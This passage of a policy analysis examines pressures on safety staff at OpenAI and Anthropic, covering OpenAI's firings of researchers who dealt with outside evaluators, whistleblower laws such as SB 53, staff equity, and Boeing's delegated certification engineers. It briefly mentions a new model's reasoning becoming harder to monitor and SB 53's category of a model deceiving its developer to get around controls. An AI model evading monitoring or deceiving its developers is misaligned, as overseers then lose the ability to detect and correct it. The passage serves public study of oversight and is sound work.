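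As in Margaret Mitchell's case at Google, a fair test would compare the three researchers with other staff who did the same thing, but the result depends heavily on which staff are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people at a company have broken a confidentiality rule, and six of them are known critics of its safety record. If the company picked three of the 60 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 1 in 1,700, which would look damning. But suppose only eight people broke the rule seriously, because only eight dealt with outside investigators, and the six critics were among them. The chance of picking three critics would then be 36 percent. The second comparison may be fairer, because people who worry about a company's safety tend to take the jobs that involve outside evaluators. Only OpenAI has the records needed to tell which comparison is closer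 to the truth.

The other evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni about a month after METR published a critical report that they had helped make possible. A damaging leak at about the same time as the report would have led any company to scrutinize its staff more closely. The three researchers heard different reasons for their dismissals. That could mean OpenAI decided whom to dismiss before it looked for reasons, or that one investigation into a group of friends turned up several problems.

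OpenAI's motives may also have been mixed, as Google's may have been when it fired Mitchell. A manager who is already tired of an employee will judge that employee's breach of trust more harshly than a favorite's, and may not notice doing so.

OpenAI has some reason to stay vague in public, since accusing named people of specific misconduct risks lawsuits and may reveal the information it wants to protect. Neither concern explains why it gave Korbak nothing in writing. It could have given each researcher a private statement of the charges and let someone outside the research organization hear their answers before deciding.

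OpenAI's vagueness about the offense also affects the staff who remain. If the firings raise the hypothetical tester's estimate of the chance of dismissal from 10 to 20 percent, the threshold for objecting doubles from $4.2 million to $8.4 million, whether or not the three deserved to lose their jobs. Staff could have avoided a specific offense and kept objecting, but OpenAI didn't name one, so they may avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including a lot of ordinary safety work.

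The three researchers lost their jobs and any unvested equity, but they were able to publish a critical letter within about a week. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until 2024, publishing it could have cost them their vested equity too.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over outside contacts before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent time in safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that they were fired for allegedly leaking confidential information, and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

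Aschenbrenner later gave his account in a podcast interview, which the blogger Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said the leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material, and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him rather than warning him again.

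OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised inside the company had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

Balesni's defense two years later was much the same as Aschenbrenner's: he had removed the sensitive parts, and everyone worked that way. The precedent weakens this defense a little, because by 2026 anyone on OpenAI's safety staff could know that the company had already fired a colleague for sharing a cleaned-up document with outsiders. But OpenAI's practice had changed since 2024, when Aschenbrenner chose his own readers. In the 2026 case, OpenAI itself had brought in METR and Redwood and made Korbak the contact.

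Aschenbrenner's account is also easier to check, because he named a document, a warning and a memo. If OpenAI told him that a memo to the board was a reason for his dismissal, it fired him partly for using the channel companies say they want staff to use. No independent body is publicly known to have examined either case.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI safety staff who report dangers. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and imposes extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI.

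The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident: harm from someone stealing or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An engineer on a product team who happens to notice a danger is probably not covered and has to rely on California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which mainly protects reports that an employer is breaking the law.

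A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's own safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer may not retaliate for such a report or use a contract or policy to prevent it.

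Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what the company is doing, and must show the reports and responses to their officers and directors at least quarterly, except any that accuse those officers or directors personally. The channel is useful when many people could have written the warning, but less so for someone like Korbak, because few people at OpenAI can have known why a new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and a detailed report would have identified its author.

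All three researchers would have a good claim to be covered employees. Korbak studied the loss of monitoring, which bears directly on the fourth kind of incident, and Balesni tested models for misaligned behavior. OpenAI might argue that Wang only managed programs, but a safety case is an assessment of risk, and the law also covers people who manage risk.

The most obvious claim probably fails because METR and Redwood Research are private organizations, and SB 53 doesn't protect reports to them, even though OpenAI had asked them to investigate. Before the researchers published their letter, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. The disclosures might well have been protected if the researchers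 had reported the same facts to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI that same week.

The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for something they said inside the company. Balesni says he discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, who are the right people to tell, but he would also need to have told them about a specific and substantial danger. A general argument for slowing AI development, such as Wang's argument for pacing, would probably not qualify. According to Constantin, the House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If either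 employee was one of the three researchers, their claim would be far stronger.

The remaining tests favor the employee, who needs to show only that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If a court thought there was a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would have dismissed Balesni for his outside contacts alone, OpenAI would win under the ordinary civil standard but not under this one, which requires a high probability. To meet it, OpenAI would probably have to open its records and show that it had dismissed staff who had not criticized it for similar breaches.

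An employee who wins can recover legal fees. A court can also order temporary relief before the trial, such as reinstatement, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered staff in deciding whether to do so. The researchers' letter is largely about that effect. An employee seeking lost pay would probably rely on section 1102.5 and ordinary wrongful dismissal claims.

SB 53 did not exist when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, but it would have fit his case better than it fits those of the three researchers. His memo to board members concerned the security of the company's most valuable secrets, and by his account OpenAI told him the memo was a reason for firing him. He would still have had to connect weak security to a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53.

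### Protection in other places

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who may receive a protected report | Does a private safety group count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Public bodies and supervisors | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force, broadened in 2025 | Government, supervisors and board members, and supervisors at some contractors | Perhaps, if the group has a contract with the employer |
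| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer's own channel and public authorities, or the public in some cases | Not for a private conversation |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors | No |

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 without employee protections, which legislators dropped from an early draft. Employees in New York can use section 740 of the state's labor law, which covers anyone who reasonably believes that their employer is breaking the law or endangering the public. It is broader than SB 53 in that coverage doesn't depend on the employee's job. Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026, and employees there can also use the state's general whistleblower act.

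The European rules go furthest. Someone may go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and seen no proper response, or if they have good reason to think the danger is imminent. This comes close to what "Right to Warn" called for. However, the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

The federal bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect people who report serious AI dangers even when no one has broken the law. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay. Senator Grassley, who had questioned Altman about OpenAI's exit agreements, introduced the bill with support from both parties. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3,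 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the law should cover outside evaluators

Even the federal bill would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. Bullock thinks this limit is probably right, and there is a good case for it. A private group has no public duty to keep secrets, and the employee would choose who received them. A law that protected reports to any organization calling itself a safety group would also protect someone who passed a company's plans to a friendly rival.

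The counterargument is that the officials who may receive a protected report often can't judge it. A state attorney general's office is good at finding out whether a company has lied, but it has few people who could read a model's chain of thought and tell whether monitoring had failed. METR can do that, which is why OpenAI brought it in.

A narrower rule might meet most of both concerns. It would protect an employee who gives information to an evaluator the company has already let in, as long as the information concerns the matter under investigation and the evaluator must keep it confidential. Aviation rules similarly bar interference with company engineers who act on the regulator's behalf. The narrower rule would probably have covered most of what Korbak describes. It would not have covered Balesni's talks with other companies or Wang's access to the executive's email, and if OpenAI fired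 the three mainly for their opinions, it could still have used those as a pretext.

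## Anthropic: mission-driven hiring and staff who own stock

Anthropic relies more openly than its rivals on hiring people who already worry about AI. A tester who would oppose an unsafe release whatever the personal consequences needs legal protection and separate pay less, so a company full of such testers might not need formal independence. But Anthropic also pays these people in stock, and since it went public in November 2026, many of them have had a lot of money to lose.

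### Where the safety staff come from

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several senior colleagues in late 2020 after disagreements over safety and the company's direction. They founded Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Some early investors had similar worries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on extinction risks, led the first large investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that paid for much of the early research and training in AI safety.

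A young researcher can get a first grant, a mentor, a desk and a job from people who mostly know one another. MATS, a training program in Berkeley, California, pairs newcomers for a few months with established researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic. Anthropic also runs a similar fellowship. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, has housed Anthropic's fellows alongside staff from independent safety groups.

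Senior people take the same route. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Carlsmith's almost seven years at the grant-maker, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He showed the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Anthropic's safety staff came by this route.

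As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried about AI. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many former colleagues there are terrified of the systems they are building. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton and leads research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Benton adds that Hubinger was working on the problem long before there was money in it.

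### Motivated workers and biased checkers

The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak made the formal case for hiring on mission in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, a worker's effort sets the chance that a project succeeds, and the employer pays a bonus, b, if it does. A motivated worker also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ in money, and θ is larger when the employer's mission is close to the worker's own. The worker weighs b + θ against the cost of effort, so the satisfaction does part of the bonus's job. If success is worth π to the employer, and the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the most profitable bonus is

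b = (π − θ) / 2

or zero, if θ is larger than π. Take a project worth $1 million, and suppose that every $100,000 of bonus or satisfaction raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The employer pays an indifferent worker a bonus of $500,000 and gets a 50 percent chance of success. A worker who values success at $400,000 needs a bonus of only $300,000 and delivers a 70 percent chance. The employer can also worry less about monitoring that worker.

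This result is about people who carry out the employer's mission, whereas a tester's job is to check it. Anthropic's mission includes building advanced AI as well as making it safe. A tester who fully shares that mission will care about harm but will also want Anthropic to remain a leading AI developer, and may dislike a delay even if they own no stock. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching staff closely to a mission can make an organization resist change.

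Anthropic's pay also differs from the model's. When the shares began trading, about 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each. Modest pay puts off applicants who mainly want money, and Anthropic no longer has this filter. In 2021 its shares were a gamble that probably appealed most to believers, but people who joined in 2026 may have had other reasons.

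*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), by Canice Prendergast, another economist, examines what kind of person an organization should want as a checker. Officials in the paper's model earn nothing extra for getting a case right, so only those who care about the outcome investigate properly. Prendergast concludes that officials should be biased, because the extra effort is worth some wrong decisions. The direction of that bias should depend on what the people they deal with want. Doctors should lean toward their patients, who generally want the correct treatment, while police officers should lean against suspects, who want to go free whether guilty or not.

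Product teams are more like suspects, since they nearly always want to launch. By Prendergast's reasoning, a safety tester should be more reluctant to release a model than the company's owners are.

But self-selection may not produce such testers. Prendergast finds that these jobs tend to attract both the people the organization would most want and those it would least want, because both groups care more about the decisions than an indifferent person does. A safety job at Anthropic should appeal to someone who fears powerful AI, but also to someone who longs to see it built and would like to help it pass the tests. Both can give a moving answer when an interviewer asks why they care about AI.

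Anthropic's position further narrows the pool of applicants. According to Benton, many safety researchers inside AI companies reason that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Anyone who rejects that argument is unlikely to apply. So most of Anthropic's safety staff probably accepted the case for building frontier models before they joined, and recruits could already be subject to the cultural capture that Kwak described in bank supervisors.

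### Exit, voice and who remains

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organization that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. In Hirschman's example, the Nigerian railway lost the customers most likely to make it improve when they switched to trucks, and the state covered its losses. Loyalty can help by keeping critics inside for longer, and their complaints carry more weight if they can credibly threaten to leave.

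Anthropic exists because of one such exit, in which OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded leaders. The same thing could happen to Anthropic. As an invented example, suppose 30 people on a safety team of 100 would openly oppose a release they thought unsafe, and a fifth of these objectors leave each year, compared with a tenth of their colleagues. Even if the company replaces everyone who leaves and 30 percent of new hires are objectors, the number of objectors on the team gradually falls to about 18. Keeping it at 30 would require 46 percent of new hires to be objectors.

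Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real rates, but three people who left in 2026 gave their reasons publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards against misuse, resigned in February. In his letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organization. He did not name a decision he thought was wrong. He said he hoped to study poetry.

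Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and explained why on September 11. He argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that outsiders can't see enough to do anything about it. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He was going to METR, which has its own ties to Anthropic, to work on independent checks.

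The third was Jacob Coxon, the former employee whom news outlets called an Anthropic whistleblower. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model. So his job was to help make models more capable, not to work on a safety team. He resigned in September in a series of posts that drew more than 100 million views. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

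On October 5, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, listed him among several "high-profile whistleblowers". According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), he criticized the companies' habit of moving fast and fixing things later, and said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. The whistleblower label is loose, because in the reported testimony he gave a warning based on inside experience and did not expose a hidden incident or complain of retaliation.

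Menin's office said Anthropic would send Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, a unit that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff. Graham presumably knew the risks better than a policy director would, but the choice also put him in the position of speaking for the company whose models his team tests.

Leaving seems to have given Coxon far more influence than he had as an employee. ABC News reported that within days of his resignation, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development needed to slow down. He wasn't solely responsible, since the Hugging Face attack and the July letter on pacing had come first. His influence was over politics and public opinion, though, and like Benton and Sharma, he could no longer question a particular test result before a launch.

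People who stay at Anthropic can evidently say alarming things too. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Few companies would welcome this from a research leader, so it counts in favor of Anthropic's culture, although a remark about the general danger is easier to tolerate than an objection that delays an imminent release.

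### Who may own Anthropic's stock

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested" trustees. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, but Anthropic pays its safety staff in it.

| Group | Stock | Formal power |
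|---|---|---|
| Trustees | None held directly | Elect four of the seven directors |
| Seven founders | About 240 million shares each, with 80 percent pledged to be given away | Control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Other staff, including safety staff | Shares as part of their pay | Ordinary votes on shares they own, plus special voting stock for a few matters |

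According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify a committee of the board. They are therefore much better protected from executives than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is, but they work much further from the test results.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The special voting stock for staff is presumably part of this arrangement. If so, people with a large financial interest in the company can override trustees who were chosen because they have no such interest.

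The word "directly" also leaves room for indirect interests. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the jobs of the four current trustees, two of whom run nonprofits. At $83 a share, the founders' pledges come to about $112 billion, and many charities will hope for some of it. There is no sign that the hope of donations has swayed a trustee, but a ban on owning shares wouldn't prevent that.

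Each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the offering price. Giving away 80 percent would leave each with about $4 billion but would not reduce the founders' power, because their majority vote comes from a single special share that the seven founders' company holds. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep that majority. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

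Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). These sales add up to exactly the 23,648,646 shares that Anthropic listed as coming from existing holders, so no other employee sold in the offering itself. Staff could still sell part of their holdings immediately outside the offering, under an unusual rule described in Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026). They may have to wait longer to sell the rest, since The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lockups than usual.

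Anthropic has also encouraged staff to donate shares. Its job advertisements once offered to match pledged shares three for one, on up to half of an employee's grant, and later ones offered one for one on up to a quarter. A pledge reduces what an employee personally loses when the share price falls, but the conflict of interest remains if the employee cares about the charity. Someone who plans to fund malaria nets or AI safety research with Anthropic shares has an unselfish reason to want the price high, and may question that reason less than a selfish one.

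### Worked example: what a delay could cost a tester

The average holding of $44 million is a poor guide to what a tester owns. Compton does not say whether the $232 billion includes the founders' shares. If it does, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million, and early employees probably raise that average well above what a typical recent recruit has. This example therefore assumes a hypothetical tester with $10 million in shares, $6 million of them unvested.

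A delay would directly cost the tester little. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at $83 a share the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. If postponing a release cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be about 0.12 percent of the company's value, or $12,000 for this tester. The share price could fall much further if investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was losing to its rivals. A 5 percent fall would cost the tester $500,000, and a 20 percent fall would cost $2 million.

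The earlier inequality, p × (V − d × H) > q × (E + F), compares this with the fear of being fired. As before, the tester has a 5 percent chance of changing the decision and a 10 percent chance of losing the job, and would earn $600,000 less over three years in another job. The share price falls by 5 percent if the objection succeeds.

| Invented case | Cost of the delay to the tester | Tester objects if V is above |
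|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500,000 | $13.7 million |
| Tester has sold all vested shares | $300,000 | $13.5 million |
| Tester has pledged half of all shares and no longer counts them | $250,000 | $7.45 million |
| Tester trusts the managers, so the chance of dismissal is 1 percent | $500,000 | $1.82 million |

Hiring for mission should raise V, the amount a tester would pay to change a bad decision. But $13.7 million is more than the value of all the shares this tester owns, so sincere concern alone may not be enough. As the last row shows, a mission-driven company helps most if it convinces staff they can object safely. Staff have to take that safety on trust, and new managers or a bad quarter could end it.

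Wealth can also make people braver. The tester who has sold $4 million of vested shares can lose the other $6 million and still live comfortably. Kokotajlo was in a much worse position, with 85 percent of his family's wealth at stake. The inequality doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every dollar equal weight.

New York's council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. This resembles the reward for honesty in Tirole's model. A 20 percent share of a hypothetical $10 million fine would be $2 million. Our tester would lose $6.6 million in shares and future pay if dismissed. Even if the fine were certain, the reward would exceed the tester's expected loss only if the chance of dismissal were below about 30 percent.

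### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the reporting channel

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off risk assessments with the chief executive. Sam McCandlish was the first to hold the role, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. At the time of the handover, McCandlish was also chief technology officer and Kaplan was chief science officer. Both are among the seven founders who each hold about 240 million shares.

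A founder has some advantages as a safety officer, being difficult and embarrassing to dismiss and, with billions of dollars, not needing the next bonus. But a 5 percent fall in the share price would cost a founder with 240 million shares about $1 billion, or $200 million counting only the fifth that the pledge lets them keep. A founder has also spent years arguing that the company should exist. Banks don't usually choose someone with these ties when they want an independent risk officer.

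The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy listed the officer's duties, such as telling the board about serious breaches of the policy, but gave no procedure for appointing or removing the officer. In the policy, Anthropic also promised staff a way to report possible breaches to the officer anonymously, with protection against retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a member of the board.

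This channel works for an employee who finds that a team skipped a required test. It works less well for one who thinks the officer and the chief executive judged a finished assessment too leniently, because a lenient judgment may break no rule. Such a report would also normally go to one of the two people who made the judgment. California's SB 53 now adds a route to directors through its quarterly reports.

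### Does stock in a cautious company reward caution?

Defenders of staff equity can reply that shareholders lose money from accidents too, especially at a company whose value depends on its reputation for safety. Employees whose shares vest over several years would still hold many of them when an accident happened, so stock should make a tester more patient than a cash bonus tied to the next launch would.

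Owning stock can give staff a financial reason to accept a delay that might prevent an accident, but only if the delay lowers the risk enough. Suppose the delay costs shareholders 5 percent of the company's value and the accident would cost them 40 percent. They gain only if the delay lowers the chance of the accident by more than 12.5 percentage points. The public might want the delay for a reduction of one point, because it bears more of the harm and because much of what Anthropic's shareholders lose by waiting goes to its competitors. In the worst case, where an AI kills everyone, owning shares gives people no additional reason to prevent it.

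As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to help build better AI, and that it would not slow down alone. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A filing is written for investors and lawyers, so it may understate what the leaders would do in a crisis. But investors set the share price, and the company has told them that its value depends on speed.

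Early trading gives another reason for doubt. Novaknown reported that the shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on November 24. That 27 percent fall in four trading days is far larger than anything one careful decision is likely to add to the share price. Staff who can sell early are also less tied to the company's long-term fate. Early sales make a tester more independent but weaken the case that owning stock makes staff patient, so Anthropic can't claim the full benefit of both independence and patience.

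If owning stock made people more cautious, Anthropic would want its trustees to own plenty of it, and the rule against their owning any would be harder to explain. The company could apply the same reasoning to testers by replacing their shares with cash or a fund that tracks the whole stock market, equal in value to their colleagues' shares at the time of the grant. Some would refuse because they expect Anthropic's shares to rise faster than the market. Besley and Ghatak's theory suggests that the most motivated would accept, and Anthropic might learn more about applicants from their response to the offer than from another interview question about the mission.

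## Boeing's in-house certification engineers

More than 1,000 Boeing employees decide, on behalf of the US government, whether Boeing's airplanes meet safety rules. Their findings carry legal authority, unlike those of safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Boeing pays and promotes these employees, so they have much the same conflict of interest as the AI labs' safety staff. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, led investigators to look closely at how the Boeing employees work.

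### How the FAA delegates its work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new US-made airliner before airlines can use it. It has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people at the manufacturers do some of the checking. Regulators in other countries do the same. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites FAA data showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

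The FAA once appointed these people one by one. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each had a contact at the FAA who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a system in which it authorizes a company to appoint a unit of its own employees. Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and chose about 1,500 people. Boeing called them authorized representatives while developing the 737 MAX, and they are now known as unit members.

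| | FAA appoints individuals | Boeing appoints, from 2009 | After the 2020 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | Boeing, but the FAA must approve new members |
| Who pays and promotes a company's engineers | The company | Boeing | Boeing |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular, with a named person | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers | Direct, and Boeing may not forbid it |

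Boeing's managers acted as intermediaries between unit members and the FAA, partly to limit how many questions reached the agency's experts. In written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), Boeing said its procedures for documenting and managing contact with the FAA helped the unit follow the agency's guidance. An international team of aviation authorities that reviewed the 737 MAX in 2019 found that these procedures kept engineers from freely raising concerns.

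Boeing paid its engineers under both systems, but the new one changed who could end their appointments. An engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. In Tirole's terms, the owner (the FAA) had controlled something the supervisor (the engineer) valued. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembers, because the FAA seldom removed anyone and in one case took more than three years to act on its doubts about an engineer's work.

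### Evidence of pressure before the crashes

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, warned in November 2011 that the new system had greatly reduced the agency's role in approving the people who worked on its behalf. Some FAA offices were also failing to track or deal with unit members who performed poorly. A 2015 audit found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee the companies, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems.

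In 2020 the inspector general counted 42 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's 1,500 unit members. Only 23 were engineers, or one for every 65 unit members, and they also had their own certification work to do. The FAA originally delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

That same month, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure, and more than 520 took part. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Thirty-nine percent had perceived "potential undue pressure", four-fifths of them more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee sometimes drops the word "potential", which makes the first finding sound firmer than it is. The survey covered people working on a range of airliners, according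 to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, so it doesn't measure pressure on the 737 MAX in particular.

The people who replied may not have been typical. If the unit had 1,500 members in 2016, about 980 did not take part. The true share who had perceived pressure could then be anywhere from 14 percent (still about 200 people), if none of the 980 had, to 79 percent, if all of them had.

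Two former leaders of the 737 MAX program told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report it. However, more than a quarter of respondents feared reporting it.

US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when companies were doing much of their own certification, and the FAA's defenders could point to that record. However, it excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes.

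### How Boeing decided to describe MCAS

In 2013 Boeing asked one of its authorized representatives to approve a plan for describing new software, called MCAS, to outsiders. MCAS automatically pushed the airplane's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing needed it because the 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the airplane handled.

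One of Boeing's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without simulator training. At a meeting in May 2013, a group of employees discussed how giving the MCAS software its own name would mean changes to manuals and training. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. It agreed to ask an authorized representative whether this was acceptable, and the representative said it was.

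The representative was supposed to act for the FAA but had agreed to a plan partly intended to limit the FAA's scrutiny. An FAA employee who saw those minutes would probably have asked why Boeing was so keen to avoid more certification work.

Boeing told the committee in a September 2020 letter that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about the software by name and described it as new, and that the 2013 team had decided to keep the name. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and that the software was technically part of the speed trim system. But it points out that the letter left out the other half of the team's decision, about what to tell outsiders.

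Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016. FAA test pilots knew this, but the FAA's pilot-training staff did not, and the training staff let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. The inspector general found that the FAA had not reviewed MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification of speed trim that would operate only in limited conditions. The international team thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have discovered that it could overpower the pilots' other controls.

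The 2013 decision was only one of many steps toward the crashes, and the representative approved it before Boeing made the software more powerful. No senior executive attended the meeting. The committee's account doesn't suggest that anyone threatened the representative, who may have sincerely thought the description was accurate. If so, this looks more like Kwak's cultural capture than material capture, because the representative judged the plan as a Boeing engineer would, by whether the wording was defensible.

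In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS, another representative did object, asking whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody told the FAA about the concern, and the rules did not require anyone to.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It bans supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA, and lets the FAA fine them personally if they do. FAA rules already required companies to prevent interference, but a manager can more easily ignore a fine on the company.

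The Act also gives the FAA back some control over appointments. Since 2022, a company that designs aircraft has needed the FAA's approval for each new unit member. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a unit member from talking to FAA staff or asking their advice.

The ban on interference works best against flagrant behavior. It covers harassment and threats meant to sway a unit member, as well as other duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA. It is much harder to prove that a disappointing raise was interference. An engineer earning $150,000 who gets a 2 percent raise instead of the expected 4 percent loses $3,000 a year, and the supervisor can easily find an innocent explanation.

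### What the 2024 panel found

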